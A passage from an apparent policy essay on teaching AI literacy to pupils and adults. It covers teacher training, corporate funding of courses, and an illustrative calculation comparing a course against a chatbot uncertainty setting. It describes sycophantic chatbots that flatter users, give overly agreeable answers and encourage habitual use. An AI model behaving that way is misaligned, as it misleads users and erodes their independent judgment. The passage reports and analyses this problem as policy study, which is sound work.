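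By the end of June 2025, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a White House pledge to provide schools with money, technology, teaching materials or training. In July, the Education Department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, for example for tutoring. The Labor Department later published its own AI-literacy framework. None of this requires schools to teach AI literacy, because states and local districts decide what American pupils learn.

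### Teachers, lesson time and adults

Many teachers would have to learn about AI before they could teach it. The German edition of the school framework reports that in the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, one in three used AI and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Almost 40% had received some training on AI. In half of the education systems surveyed, trained teachers were less likely to report a strong need for more training.

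These figures probably overstate how many teachers could help pupils with overconfidence. A teacher may be good at planning lessons with ChatGPT but not know how to run a calibration exercise. The OECD and European Union recommend that training cover teaching methods as well as tools, and warn that expecting schools to teach AI literacy without extra time and resources could burden teachers further.

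Canada's national AI strategy promises "AI learning kits" for 3,000 of the country's 420,000 public educators, or one in 140, according to a Policy Options article by Mia Travers-Hayward, a policy analyst at the Canadian Teachers' Federation.

A single workshop takes little lesson time. French pupils spent two hours on Clerc and colleagues' workshop, about 0.2% of a 900-hour school year. Repeated practice takes longer and has to share lesson time with the other AI-literacy topics in the school framework, which include energy use, copyright, bias and the design of AI systems.

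Its advice to spread AI literacy across subjects could help, because calibration training carries over poorly from one subject to another. Pupils would benefit from rating their confidence in history as well as in maths. But if all teachers share the responsibility, each may assume that the others are providing this practice.

Schools reach many of the people who use AI most. Rostan, in *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, cites surveys in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools at least several times a week. But schools reach adults slowly. If every 15-year-old took a course starting this year, the oldest people who had taken it would be 25 in ten years.

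Adults' access to AI training depends largely on their employers. Large companies can hire trainers, while small ones often need public help. The German agency refers them to a national network of around 100 AI trainers who advise small and medium-sized firms. People who are retired, unemployed or using a chatbot at home can take free online courses if they look for them. Paul has little reason to look, because he doesn't know that the Fiat was wrong.

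### Who pays for the courses

AI companies pay for a good deal of the teaching. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States, in five years. That is about $58 per teacher, enough for a workshop or an online course but not for much individual coaching.

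Randi Weingarten, the union's president, supports the partnership because she wants teachers to be in charge of how AI enters their classrooms and to set sensible limits on it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said the academy would help teachers use AI better and let them tell technology companies how to make AI that serves children better. If the companies act on what teachers tell them, the academy could improve their products as well as lessons. The companies may also gain customers, because teachers who learn on one company's chatbot are likely to bring it into their classrooms.

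The Canadian Teachers' Federation is more suspicious. Travers-Hayward criticises the Canadian government for treating literacy as a way to build trust in AI, and trust as a way to get more people to use it. In the federation's survey of more than 6,200 teachers, one English teacher described pupils who, when told to write about their favourite memory, asked ChatGPT what it was. Travers-Hayward wants teachers and students to lead the design of AI-literacy programmes, and wants the programmes to put understanding AI's risks ahead of enthusiasm for using it. The criticism of trust-building seems right for overconfidence, because people who already believe a chatbot too readily don't need a course that makes them trust it more.

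The conflict of interest in product design could recur in these courses. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot frequently has more reason to pay for lessons on writing prompts than for lessons on how the chatbot flatters them. It could leave sycophancy out of a course without including anything false, and few teachers would notice.

The school framework is some evidence against this worry. CodeAI (formerly Code.org), a nonprofit whose donors have included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, helped develop it. Yet in one of the framework's activities, pupils study screenshots of chatbots and discuss whether "overly-agreeable responses" and counts of consecutive days of use might be there to keep people using an app. However, two public bodies published the framework after consulting more than 2,000 people, and a course that a company writes and pays for alone would not have that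 protection.

Courses are also easier than chatbots for outsiders to correct. A teacher can read a lesson, remove an advertisement from it and add an exercise, but can't retrain a model. Researchers could test whether the conflict affects what people learn by comparing company-funded courses with independent ones. They would show learners right and wrong answers from the funder's own chatbot, then measure how well the learners told them apart and how sure they became. If a company objected to including its own chatbot's mistakes in the lessons, teachers would have a good reason to look for another course.

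Travers-Hayward does not think AI literacy is enough. A bill before the Canadian parliament would create a commission to set safety rules for online services that children use. Travers-Hayward wants it to cover AI tutors and to hold companies accountable for sycophantic chatbots that spare pupils the effort they need to learn. This teachers' organisation, whose members would have to teach AI literacy, is therefore asking for changes to the products as well.

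### An illustrative calculation of reach

Suppose a course reaches 20% of chatbot users and cuts their acceptance of wrong answers by 25%, and half of that effect is left after a year. These numbers are only illustrative. If all users had been accepting equally many wrong answers, the total after a year would be lower by

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Developers could instead change a default setting so that chatbots show how uncertain they are or ask for the user's own guess first. If this change reached everyone and cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10%, it would reduce the total four times as much as the course does. The course would have to reach 80% of users to match it.

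The assumptions about the course are fairly generous. The page of text that Estonian students read lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by about 13%, and that could have been chance. If the effect of the course in Bihar kept fading as it did in the first four months, about half of it would remain after a year, which matches the assumption here. The 10% for the setting is harder to judge. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, people with a well-calibrated AI over-relied about a third less than people with an overconfident one, but none of the uncertainty displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested reliably helped.

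Even a course that stopped people from accepting any wrong answers would reduce the total by only 10%, the same as the setting, if it reached 20% of people and half of its effect remained after a year. The table shows some changes that would make the course reduce the total by more than the setting does.

| Change to the assumptions | Reduction from the course after a year | Reduction from the setting after a year |
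|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 10% |
| The course reaches 90% of users | 11.25% | 10% |
| The course cuts acceptance by 60% and none of the effect fades | 12% | 10% |
| Only one user in five keeps the setting on | 2.5% | 2% |
| Developers remove the setting within the year | 2.5% | 0% |

The changes that favour the course by making the setting less effective are more plausible. Many users dislike designs that slow them down and might turn such a setting off. If the companies that adopted the setting had a fifth of the market, it would also reach only a fifth of use, whereas people who have taken a course can apply what they learned to any chatbot.

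The effect also depends on who takes the course. If the 20% who took it had accounted for half of all the wrong answers people accepted, the reduction would be 6.25% instead of 2.5%. A school or employer can try to reach such people by teaching those who use AI most. A voluntary course may instead attract people who are already careful.

The calculation leaves out the right answers that the setting or a course can lead people to reject. If a user accepts 72 right answers and about ten wrong ones out of every 100 that a chatbot gives, accepting 10% fewer of the wrong ones saves them from about one error. But if the setting also made them reject 2% of the right answers they used to accept, they would lose between one and two of those and be slightly worse off overall.

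The setting helps only while it is in place, whereas people who took the course keep some of what they learned. Even so, if the course's effect kept halving every year, the setting would match the course's total benefit over all future years in just under nine months. Whether a developer would voluntarily keep the setting that long depends on how much it lowers the product's ratings and use. A developer could withdraw an unpopular setting as quickly as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.
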